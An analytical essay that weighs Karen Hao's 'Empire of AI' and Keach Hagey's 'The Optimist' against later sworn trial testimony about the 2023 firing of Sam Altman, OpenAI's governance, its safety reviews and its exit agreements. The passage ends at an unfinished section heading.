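# Karen Hao's "Empire of AI" and Keach Hagey's "The Optimist" as evidence about OpenAI's leadership

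## The firing of Sam Altman and the two books about it

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed him, saying that he had not been candid with it. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were off the board. Two American journalists published books that reconstruct the episode on 20 May 2025. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* is a biography of Altman, who cooperated with her. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is a critical history of the company and its industry, and OpenAI declined to help with it.

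### How OpenAI was governed in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise capital. Investors and employees could hold a share in that company and earn a capped profit, but control stayed with the nonprofit's board, whose job was to advance the mission. The nonprofit still governed everything OpenAI did, as OpenAI (2023) said when it announced the firing, and the independent directors held no equity. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, had a minority stake and no seat on the board.

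This arrangement made Altman unusually easy to fire. Some founders of large technology companies, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, hold enough voting shares that no board can dismiss them. Altman held no controlling stake, so he kept his job only as long as the directors had confidence in him. Under the bylaws, a majority of them could remove a fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

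They also needed fewer votes, because three directors had left during 2023, cutting the board from nine members to six and a majority from five votes to four. Altman and some of the other directors could not agree on who should fill the empty seats, according to a report the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried during the crisis.

Three of the six board members worked at OpenAI. Altman had founded the phone-app company Loopt and run the startup investor Y Combinator before he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the company's president, chaired the board and was Altman's closest ally. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, was chief scientist and one of the best-known AI researchers. The other three were the independent directors: Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and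 Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was not on the board, but she ran the research, product and safety teams, and both sides would need her.

### Five days in November 2023

Sutskever and the three independent directors cast the four votes to fire Altman. Around noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, they told Altman on a video call, which he joined from Las Vegas with a few minutes' warning. Within half an hour, Sutskever told Brockman on a second call. Brockman would lose the chairmanship, but the directors wanted him to stay as president. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

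The directors explained the firing in one sentence and gave no example. They wrote that, after a "deliberative review process", they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities. They wrote much more about Murati, whom they named interim chief executive and called "exceptionally qualified" for the role.

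Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. At a staff meeting, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told employees in a memo that the board had not acted in response to malfeasance. Staff were understandably baffled, since the board had accused Altman of a lack of candor, Lightcap had ruled out wrongdoing, and nobody had described anything Altman had done.

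One reason for the board's silence, Hagey writes, was that Murati had given it some of its most detailed evidence against Altman, and the directors felt they could not reveal this (quoted before the book's publication by the blogger Manton, 2025). They had counted on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent successor, but she was soon leading the revolt against them. Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers both books, concludes from Hagey's account that Murati and Sutskever set the firing in motion by bringing the board their complaints about Altman's honesty and management, although many people at the time assumed that the independent directors had started it. If that is right, the board had built its case on two insiders who both stopped supporting it within a week.

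Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return. On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign and let him back, then let the deadline for a deal pass. On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator, while Murati and other executives pushed for a new board. The directors refused. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch and the third person to run OpenAI in three days. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

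Microsoft announced on Monday 20 November that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. The same day, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned, and 745 of about 770 eventually signed it. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, because anyone who quit could go to work there.

The letter is weaker evidence about Altman than the number of signatures suggests. The signatories had not seen what the board had seen, and many had money at stake because the firing had put at risk a planned share sale that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter does show that nearly the whole staff was prepared to side with Altman over a board that would not explain itself.

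Three days after helping to remove Altman, Sutskever publicly apologized for his part in it and signed the letter demanding that the board step down.

That left the three independent directors alone, and late on Tuesday they settled. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The economist Lawrence Summers joined, as did Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, who became chair. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman accepted an internal inquiry into his conduct. The law firm WilmerHale conducted the inquiry and concluded in March 2024 that his behavior "did not mandate removal", after which he rejoined the board.

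The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, and they used it, but they could not make employees stay or investors wait. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, they backed down when they realized that the company might collapse without him.

### Two reporters, one with access

The board's single sentence left room for many theories. Some people blamed a plot by effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Others thought that Altman had broken the law, or that Sutskever wanted the company for himself. Toner gave some of the board's reasons publicly in May 2024, but a full reconstruction had to wait until reporters got the participants to talk.

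Hagey was a business journalist. At the *Wall Street Journal* she had covered the television industry and led a team that won an award for its coverage of the power struggle inside the media company Viacom. She had also written a book about Viacom's controlling owner, Sumner Redstone. This work prepared her reasonably well to write about a boardroom fight. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* recounts that *The Optimist* grew out of a profile of Altman that she and her colleague Berber Jin published in the *Journal* in the spring of 2023, months before the firing. Her publisher says she drew on more than two hundred interviews. Altman sat for some of them, as did many of the people around him.

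Hao trained as a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and worked briefly at a startup before turning to journalism. In 2019 *MIT Technology Review* sent her to OpenAI for three days to write the first major profile of the laboratory. She described the visit in an interview with Cadwalladr (2026), *'It's not progress, and we can stop it'*. She had expected an open organization, since OpenAI presented itself as one, but found that it closely controlled what she could see and whom she could meet. At her first meeting, with Brockman and Sutskever, she asked why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem in particular, which she thought was an easy question. As she remembers it, Brockman paused for about twelve seconds.

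For her 2020 profile of OpenAI, Hao interviewed nearly three dozen people, and she argued that competition and the need for money were eroding the openness OpenAI was founded on. The company then refused to speak to her for three years. Hao says she later learned that Altman had written to his staff about the article. In her paraphrase, he called it bad for the company and likely to hurt its fundraising, but told them to do good work and prove her wrong, since a public fight would only draw more attention to it.

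Hao found other ways to report on the company. By November 2023 she was already researching her book, and she used that material in an article that she and Charlie Warzel wrote during the crisis. The programmer Willison (2023) recommended the article that Monday for details he had seen nowhere else. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that OpenAI's press office once invited her to interview employees at its San Francisco headquarters, then withdrew the invitation.

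Published figures for the size of Hao's research differ, mostly because they count different things. Deck counts more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees, along with dozens of the company's competitors and critics. Big Think gives a total of more than 260 people. Another published figure, about 300, is probably a count of interviews, with some people interviewed more than once. She also had OpenAI memos and Slack messages. Much of her reporting had nothing to do with the boardroom. In the prologue, which a bookseller published as *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, Hao describes traveling to five continents and meeting, among others, data workers in Kenya and Colombia and people in Chile worried about how much water data centers use.

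Hao told Big Think that, shortly before the books came out, Altman posted a message online saying that some books about him were on the way and that people should read the two in which he had taken part. Only three were coming, so she took this as advice to avoid hers. The post drew a good deal of attention to her book, she said, and OpenAI itself did not respond after publication. This account relies on Hao's paraphrase of the post and her interpretation of Altman's motive. He may have recommended the books he took part in without meaning to discourage people from reading hers.

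Hagey's access to Altman let her put criticisms to him and print his replies, which matters in a book full of other people's complaints about him. But the replies were not necessarily informative. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Optimist*, he mostly equivocated when she asked whether turning OpenAI into a business had helped start the arms race its founders wanted to prevent. In *On Sam Altman*, Haggstrom (2025), a disappointed reader, found him "an opaque and distant character throughout".

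Access can also be a drawback, because a reporter who depends on a source has a reason to keep him happy. Hao told Cadwalladr that technology companies exploit this by feeding information to struggling publications and expecting their own version of events in return. Nobody has shown that Hagey made such a bargain. The Economist's reviewer called her book "the authorised version" but said it was no hagiography. Transformer's reviewer, who preferred her book to Hao's, thought she sometimes gave Altman the last word too readily, especially on the dispute over the exit agreements that OpenAI had departing employees sign.

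Hao had no such relationship to protect, and The Economist thought the company's coldness made her account sharper. But because the company refused to cooperate, she had to present Altman's side through old statements, leaked messages and other people's memories. Employees who talk to a reporter against their company's wishes are also more likely than their colleagues to have a grievance, and Hao had a history with OpenAI herself. Outsiders also sometimes have to trust documents that no insider will check for them. In December 2025 Hao corrected a comparison of water use in Chile that was wrong by a factor of 1,000 because of an error in a government document, though this mistake does not affect her account of the firing.

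The two reporters worked under nearly opposite conditions, but they largely agree on the events of November 2023. Transformer's reviewer found that Hao confirms, and often expands on, virtually everything Hagey reports. This agreement is strong evidence, though weaker than two fully independent investigations would provide. Only a handful of people took part in the decisive conversations, so both authors must have relied on many of the same witnesses, and one witness's faulty memory could have misled them both. Hao finished writing in January 2025, and neither author could check those memories against the participants' sworn accounts, which came only after both books were published.

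## What the books report about Altman's candor, and what witnesses later swore

The sworn accounts come from a lawsuit mainly about money and charity law. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming they had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. He also owned a competitor, xAI. His lawyers wanted to portray Altman as untrustworthy, so they questioned most of the people involved in the firing, first in depositions during 2025 and then before a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

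Musk lost his lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors found that he had brought his claims too late, so the court made no finding on whether Altman had told the truth to his board or anyone else.

Altman testified on 12 May. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations. His general denial has to serve as his answer to many of them.

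### What Altman told the board

Hagey set out the accusations in a *Wall Street Journal* article in March 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes the article as an excerpt from her forthcoming book. The blogger Zvi listed the accusations in *OpenAI #12*. He thinks the board was right to fire Altman, so his list is more useful as a guide to what Hagey reported than for its verdict. Hao reports nearly the same accusations.

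The easiest complaint to check is Hagey's report that Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022. Toner swore that the directors found out from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. The Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about not being told of the release. Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but both she and Toner were describing their own experience. Because the complaint is about an omission, it can hold even if Altman said nothing false.

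Toner accused Altman of making a false statement about safety approvals. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), to review potentially risky models before release. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then the company's leading model, and Toner found that it had approved only one. In court, Toner complained more broadly that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Local News Matters (2026). The allegation about the approvals is potentially one of the strongest, because the DSB's own records could confirm or refute it without relying on anyone's memory of a conversation. Even if Toner was right about the approvals, though, the records would not show whether Altman had lied or had simply been careless.

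Microsoft also tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and Hagey reports that Altman did not tell the board. Toner testified that she learned Microsoft had released a version without approval, and that she "was used to the board not being informed about things". Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the company needed safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the India test was one of the warning signs that led to Altman's firing. But Microsoft ran the test, so the case against Altman depends on when he knew about it and why he did not report it.

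Hagey also reports that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. He said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. At the trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, brought up Altman's 2023 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Altman had told the committee that he held no equity in OpenAI, but had not mentioned an indirect interest through another company he had invested in. Asked about his outside investments, Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate.

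Zilis partly supported his account. She described a proposal for OpenAI to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman both had a stake. She said they disclosed their interests and did not vote, but the deal still struck her as "super out of left field". Their disclosure about Helion does not answer the directors' complaint about the Startup Fund, which was that Altman had not told them.

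Zvi considers one accusation, about Toner's board seat, sufficient on its own to justify the firing. In October 2023 Toner co-authored a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's products. She testified that Altman asked to speak to her about it and was worried because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Hagey reports that Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over the paper, and that McCauley had said no such thing.

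In his deposition on 1 October 2025, partly available online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever remembered the paper as praising OpenAI's competitor Anthropic and said he thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. So Altman was not alone in wanting her to go, and a chief executive may reasonably object when a director publicly criticizes the company. None of this would excuse inventing a colleague's opinion to win a vote. But that part of the accusation depends on exactly what Altman said to Sutskever in private, and Altman denies setting out to deceive the board.

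### What he told his executives

Hagey reports that Altman promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, that they could set the direction of the company's research. She writes that OpenAI lost months of work to the confusion and that Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman. In his deposition, Sutskever confirmed the core of this, saying that Altman had told the two men "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked whether he perceived that as lying, his own lawyer objected and the questioning moved on without an answer.

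The question was fair, because a manager who tells two people what each wants to hear may be deceiving them or may be putting off a decision he does not want to make. Sutskever had not always distinguished the two. His complaint that Altman neither accepted nor rejected conditions set by Dario Amodei, a research leader who later co-founded Anthropic, was about indecision, but he filed it under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other".

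Murati's complaints were mostly about management too. According to Hagey, Brockman reported to Murati but went directly to Altman whenever they disagreed. After she raised her concerns, Altman brought the head of human resources to their one-on-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. She had been unhappy since at least September 2022, when she wrote in a document that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). In the document, which she apparently gave to Altman herself, she asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not have to hear them from others.

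Under oath, Murati stood by these criticisms and called them "completely management related". But she also said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when asked whether she had found him candid by the fall of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always".

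### The legal department and GPT-4 Turbo

One of Murati's accusations is specific enough to trace from the original messages to sworn testimony. It concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Murati said Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's.

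Murati passed screenshots to Sutskever, who was collecting evidence for the independent directors. He had already told them about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. One section, "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", covered the GPT-4 Turbo episode. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

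Hagey reported the episode in much the same way and added that the company's top lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him. Her readers would probably have thought the matter fairly well settled.

The account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode looked weaker when Eddy questioned Sutskever about it in the deposition. Sutskever said that every screenshot in that section had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. At the time he thought he knew, but he had only what Murati had told him, and he "fully believed" her. He had learned no facts since then that changed his view of the episode, but he said he had learned that secondhand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation".

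Murati could give a firsthand account, which Sutskever could not. Musk's lawyers played her deposition to the jury on 6 May 2026. When asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling her the truth about the legal department, she answered "No". Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported that she had confirmed with Kwon that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing", and that she then made sure the model went through the DSB, to be safe.

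In a deposition played the same day, Toner gave a different account, testifying that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and that Altman told the board none was necessary. Molo drew on this account when he asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely said it did not need one. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer concerned directors' duties and is not evidence that the events happened.

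Murati and Toner could both be right if the review took place after the release, or if they had different versions of the model in mind, but this is speculation. Murati was better placed to know, since she ran the product and safety teams and says she arranged the review. If her account is correct, the model got its safety check despite what Altman told her, and the most alarming version of the story is wrong. Her accusation that he misreported the lawyer's opinion would still stand. Altman might have misunderstood Kwon, and Murati's word for the discrepancy was "misalignment". Kwon's account of what he told Altman would be better evidence than anyone else's summary, but Sutskever never asked him for it.

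### Why the board would not name its source

On Hagey's account, the directors gave the public no examples because they feared exposing Murati. Publishing the GPT-4 Turbo story, for instance, would have identified her immediately.

Zvi points out that protecting Murati does not explain why the board kept its reasoning from her. Hagey reports that the directors asked her to become interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman. They seem to have told her later that weekend. In the early hours of Monday she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive.

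Toner remembered the problem differently. She testified that Murati was unwilling to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati did not seem to see that she could do this herself. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also complained that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had mattered.

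The directors were apparently waiting for Murati to vouch for their decision, while she was waiting for them to justify it. She exchanged 78 text messages with Altman in 14 hours about whether he could return, and her signature was the first on the employees' letter. Murati said under oath that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification because she feared that the company would fall apart. Her change of sides suggests that she never considered her complaints sufficient grounds for what the board did. It does not prove that the complaints were false, because someone can believe that a chief executive is sometimes deceptive and still prefer him to a collapse.

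### The former directors and Altman in court

Toner told the jury that no single incident had caused the firing. According to CBS News, she testified that the board spoke of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley listed "buckets of concerns" and said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also testified that Altman's behavior had spread to others and produced a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

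Sutskever testified in person on 11 May and repeated the main accusation from his memo. He added that Altman's conduct did not help the company reach "any grand goal", including building AGI safely. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) took its headline from this testimony, but his deposition suggests that the headline overstates what he did. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. He compiled the memo after the independent directors asked for evidence.

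Altman testified the next day. Molo opened by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, after a pause, "I think so". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he disagreed with Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley and would not concede that the board had fired him for lying. He called the episode miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When pressed on whether he had misled people in business, he said "I do not think so", according to DW. Lopatto (2026) noted in a live blog from the courtroom that Molo kept listing people who had called Altman a liar until the judge wanted him to move on. The length of that list does not help establish whether a particular statement was false.

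Altman's lawyers elicited more about the firing from Sutskever than from Altman. Sutskever testified that the process had been "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. In his memo he had suggested people for the directors to interview, including Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman that he described as part of a "subtle retaliation" against Murati. He did not know whether the directors had spoken to any of these people, and could not recall discussing it. He had not spoken to them himself, and when Eddy asked why, he said that it had not occurred to him.

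He also said that on the weekend after the firing, there was a brief discussion of a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and remembered Toner as the director most in favor. This may add to doubts about the board's judgment, but the talks began after the vote, so they are weak evidence of why the directors fired Altman.

### How much of the evidence is independent

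Sutskever's deposition suggests that honest directors could have relied, without checking, on a colleague who had herself relied on someone else. He admitted, for instance, that a claim in the memo about Altman's departure from Y Combinator had reached him from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap. Zvi's argument that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members are lying about what happened leaves out this possibility.

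The number of accusers is a poor guide to the strength of the case against Altman, because some of them repeat one person's account. The GPT-4 Turbo story appears in the Sutskever memo, in Hagey's reporting and in the trial testimony, but the account of what Altman told Murati comes from Murati each time. Much the same is true of her complaints about Brockman and human resources. Other allegations have separate origins, so they support each other better than several retellings of one complaint would. Toner looked into the DSB approvals herself, Sutskever heard Altman's promises about research firsthand, and several directors could say whether anyone had told them about ChatGPT.

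The trial also drew on the same people whose complaints the books describe, Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, so testimony that matches a book may simply be the same person telling the same story twice. The one useful exception is Sutskever's testimony about Hagey's *Journal* article. He swore that he had not spoken to her for it, so his answers offer a small independent test of it. He confirmed her report that he had been waiting for the balance of the board to change. He rejected her statement that he had expected employees to cheer the firing, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

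Witnesses under oath have a reason to be careful, because knowingly lying can be a crime and an opposing lawyer can ask how they know what they claim. Sutskever, for example, made admissions about the DSB that readers could not have learned from the memo. But sworn testimony can still rely on hearsay or on memories that have faded over two years.

Testifying under oath also doesn't remove a witness's interests. Murati now runs a competing AI company, Toner and McCauley have their decision to fire Altman to defend, and Altman was a defendant whose job Musk was trying to take away. Sutskever has founded a competitor too, but when he testified, his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He had a great deal to lose by damaging OpenAI, which gives his criticism of Altman some extra weight.

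Messages and documents from the time are less affected by hindsight. Murati wrote her list of complaints more than a year before the firing and long before Musk sued, so she cannot have invented her frustration for the trial. But she was also the main source of the screenshots in the memo, and an accuser choosing screenshots can leave out what came before or after. Her texts with Altman show both sides of a conversation, but they date from after the firing and are mostly about whether he could come back.

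## How Hagey and Hao explain OpenAI's culture and Altman's conduct

Hagey looks to Altman's earlier career to explain why so many people complained about what he told them. She finds colleagues making similar complaints more than a decade before the firing. Hao reports some of the same episodes but thinks the kind of company Altman was running matters more.

### Hagey: similar complaints at three organizations

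As a student at Stanford, Altman started Loopt, which made a phone app that showed people where their friends were. According to Transformer, Hagey reports that "much of the senior management" complained to Loopt's board that he sometimes said things that weren't true. Later, a dozen senior leaders asked for a new chief executive. The board kept Altman, and one of its members has since denied that the attempts to remove him were serious.

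Mark Jacobstein, an older employee whom Loopt's investors had asked to act as Altman's "babysitter", described to Hagey a "blurring" between what Altman thought he could perhaps accomplish and what he had already accomplished.

Hagey also describes how Altman handled privacy fears about Loopt's app, which tracked people's locations. He raised the fears himself with anyone who would listen, and presented Loopt as the company careful enough to prevent misuse. In Washington he suggested that lawmakers could regulate the industry early and that Loopt could help them write the rules. Transformer's reviewer found the resemblance to OpenAI's lobbying striking. But an honest founder with a risky product might do the same, so the episode is better evidence of how Altman persuades people than of whether he tells them the truth.

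Altman became president of Y Combinator in 2014. Jessica Livingston, one of its founders, was "surprised and hurt" to learn how much time he was spending on OpenAI, and Hagey reports that she did not speak to him for years. Hao adds that when Altman left Y Combinator in 2019, the press reported that he would become its chairman, a title he never held. In her account, he had proposed the idea to the partners and then announced it without their agreement.

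Why Altman left Y Combinator is still in dispute. He says nobody fired him and that he did not resist leaving. Paul Graham, the Y Combinator co-founder who had chosen him as president, denies that distrust was the reason. But Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a *New Yorker* profile of Altman that Graham had privately told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) recommends the profile as meticulously researched and notes that Altman gave Farrow and Marantz many interviews.

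Another Y Combinator partner defended Altman to Hagey as a moral person who tries to do the right thing. The partner said that Altman avoids conflict and communicates poorly, and that "sometimes he moves so quickly that he breaks trust". This is a serious alternative to calling Altman a liar, though Transformer's reviewer thought it a feeble defense. Someone who hates saying no could easily leave Sutskever and Pachocki each believing that he would direct OpenAI's research. Altman himself told Farrow and Marantz that he had tended "to be too much of a conflict avoider". Conflict avoidance explains Toner's allegation about the safety approvals less well, because answering a director's factual question about approvals involves no conflict to avoid.

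Hagey explains events partly by character, but she also considers OpenAI's legal structure unstable. The company needed billions of dollars from investors, who had no vote on a board that could dismiss the chief executive they were backing. A more candid chief executive might have kept the directors' trust for longer, but the investors would have been just as exposed if he lost it.

### Hao: the AI company as an empire

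Hao writes that she has found "only one metaphor" for the leading AI companies, and that is empires. In passages on Goodreads' *Empire of AI Quotes*, she describes how European colonial powers seized resources that were not theirs and exploited the people they subjugated. They justified this by claiming that they were superior and modern, and that they had to compete with other empires.

Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires. They take data from the internet, including writers' and artists' work. They rely on cheap labor, such as the outsourced worker in Kenya who, as Deck recounts, earned a couple of dollars an hour filtering violent and toxic text. Their data centers need land, energy, water and minerals, often from places where people have little say. They also hire so many of the leading researchers that few independent experts remain to check their claims. Hao acknowledges that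 these companies do not use the "overt violence and brutality" of colonial rule.

In Hao's account, OpenAI justifies all this by its mission of building AGI for everyone's benefit. She thinks the mission may have begun as sincere idealism but became a formula for gathering talent, money and resources, and that it works because it is so vague. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* reproduces her list of what the mission has meant over the years. In 2015 it meant a nonprofit free of financial pressure that shared its research. By 2016 Sutskever was writing privately that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Later the mission meant taking investors' money, then selling access to a model that OpenAI kept to itself, and by 2024 giving people AI tools free or at a low price.

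Hao opens her book with Altman's firing because she thinks it exposed how little the nonprofit board controlled. In her account, the board could remove him but could not establish a new order afterward. She sees little reason to trust the industry's larger promises when the company that promised to put humanity ahead of profit could not uphold its own rules for a week.

Replacing Altman would therefore not solve the problem as Hao sees it. His successor would need the same data, chips and investors, and face the same competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over Altman's leadership, but their company builds large models in much the same way, and it does not satisfy Hao either. She wants to change how companies develop AI, whoever runs them. Her favorite example is Te Hiku, a Māori organization in New Zealand that built a speech recognition tool to help preserve its language. According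 to MIT Technology Review, where Hao used to work, volunteers supplied the recordings and the model ran on two graphics processors, while companies like OpenAI use thousands. "The only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local," she told Mahale in *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI's inevitability*.

### Factions, secrecy and belief in AGI

Hao describes competing factions inside OpenAI: researchers who wanted to explore, safety staff who feared what advanced AI might do, and a startup camp that wanted to release products. Altman often seemed to agree with all of them. Before the release of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, she reports, he privately told safety staff that OpenAI needed to invest more in their research and pressed product staff, also in private, to keep going. One person who worked with him for several years told her that you feel you are making progress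 with him, then realize you were "just running in place". None of the OpenAI insiders she interviewed could say definitively what he believes.

The worst split came in 2020. Safety researchers had been stunned to discover how much of OpenAI's technology Altman had promised Microsoft in return for its 2019 investment, and Hao reports that the terms differed from what he had led them to expect. They also objected to how quickly the company was commercializing its new language model, GPT-3. Dario Amodei left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. Willison (2023) quotes a press report, based on three people's accounts, that the group had first gone to the board and tried to have Altman pushed out. If so, an earlier board had already turned down a demand to remove Altman before the directors fired him in 2023.

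Many of the staff believed they were close to building AGI, which raised the stakes of ordinary office disputes. A manager who tells people what they want to hear is an irritation at most companies, but some OpenAI employees thought their manager might come to control the most powerful technology ever made. Deck recounts from Hao's book that at two company retreats Sutskever burned a wooden effigy representing a deceitful superintelligence. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026), Hao spoke of "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley and said that the concept of AGI has no scientific grounding. Her book quotes a 2013 blog post in which Altman wrote that the most successful founders are trying to create "something closer to a religion", and that a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it.

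OpenAI's secrecy made it harder for outsiders to judge the company's claims. Hao reports, for instance, that when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a range of professional exams, it had not comprehensively checked whether the questions and answers were in the training data. Other researchers could not check because they had no access to the data.

ChatGPT put this divided company under much greater strain. It became the fastest-growing consumer application in Silicon Valley's history while staff scrambled to keep up. But the launch cannot fully explain the disorder, because Murati had complained of "constant panic" two months earlier.

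### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox found one reason why so few former employees had publicly criticized OpenAI. People leaving the company had to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. According to Piper's report, which Willison quotes, anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

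Altman apologized. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents, a statement that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* sets beside Piper's findings. He also wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

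Vox then obtained company documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. The plainest wording, in a separation letter, gave people 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. Kwon had signed that letter, according to a Vox passage that Hasnain quotes.

Hao presents the affair as another example of Altman lying, while Hagey is more inclined to leave his denial unchallenged. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause or knew how the company used it, so Hao's conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the signature alone supports. But to accept his denial, readers must believe that he overlooked a provision affecting a large part of his employees' wealth in documents he had signed.

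Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, accused Altman of dishonesty in a court filing supporting Musk's lawsuit. He said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how involved he was in them, according to Fortune (2025).

Whatever Altman knew, the agreements support Hao's claim that AI companies control what the public can learn about them. The provision lasted about five years, and several executives besides Altman could have noticed it. OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and said it would release former employees from most of the non-disparagement terms. By then Hagey and Hao were well into their research, so the agreements may have kept some former employees from talking to them.

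### Whether the pattern shows character

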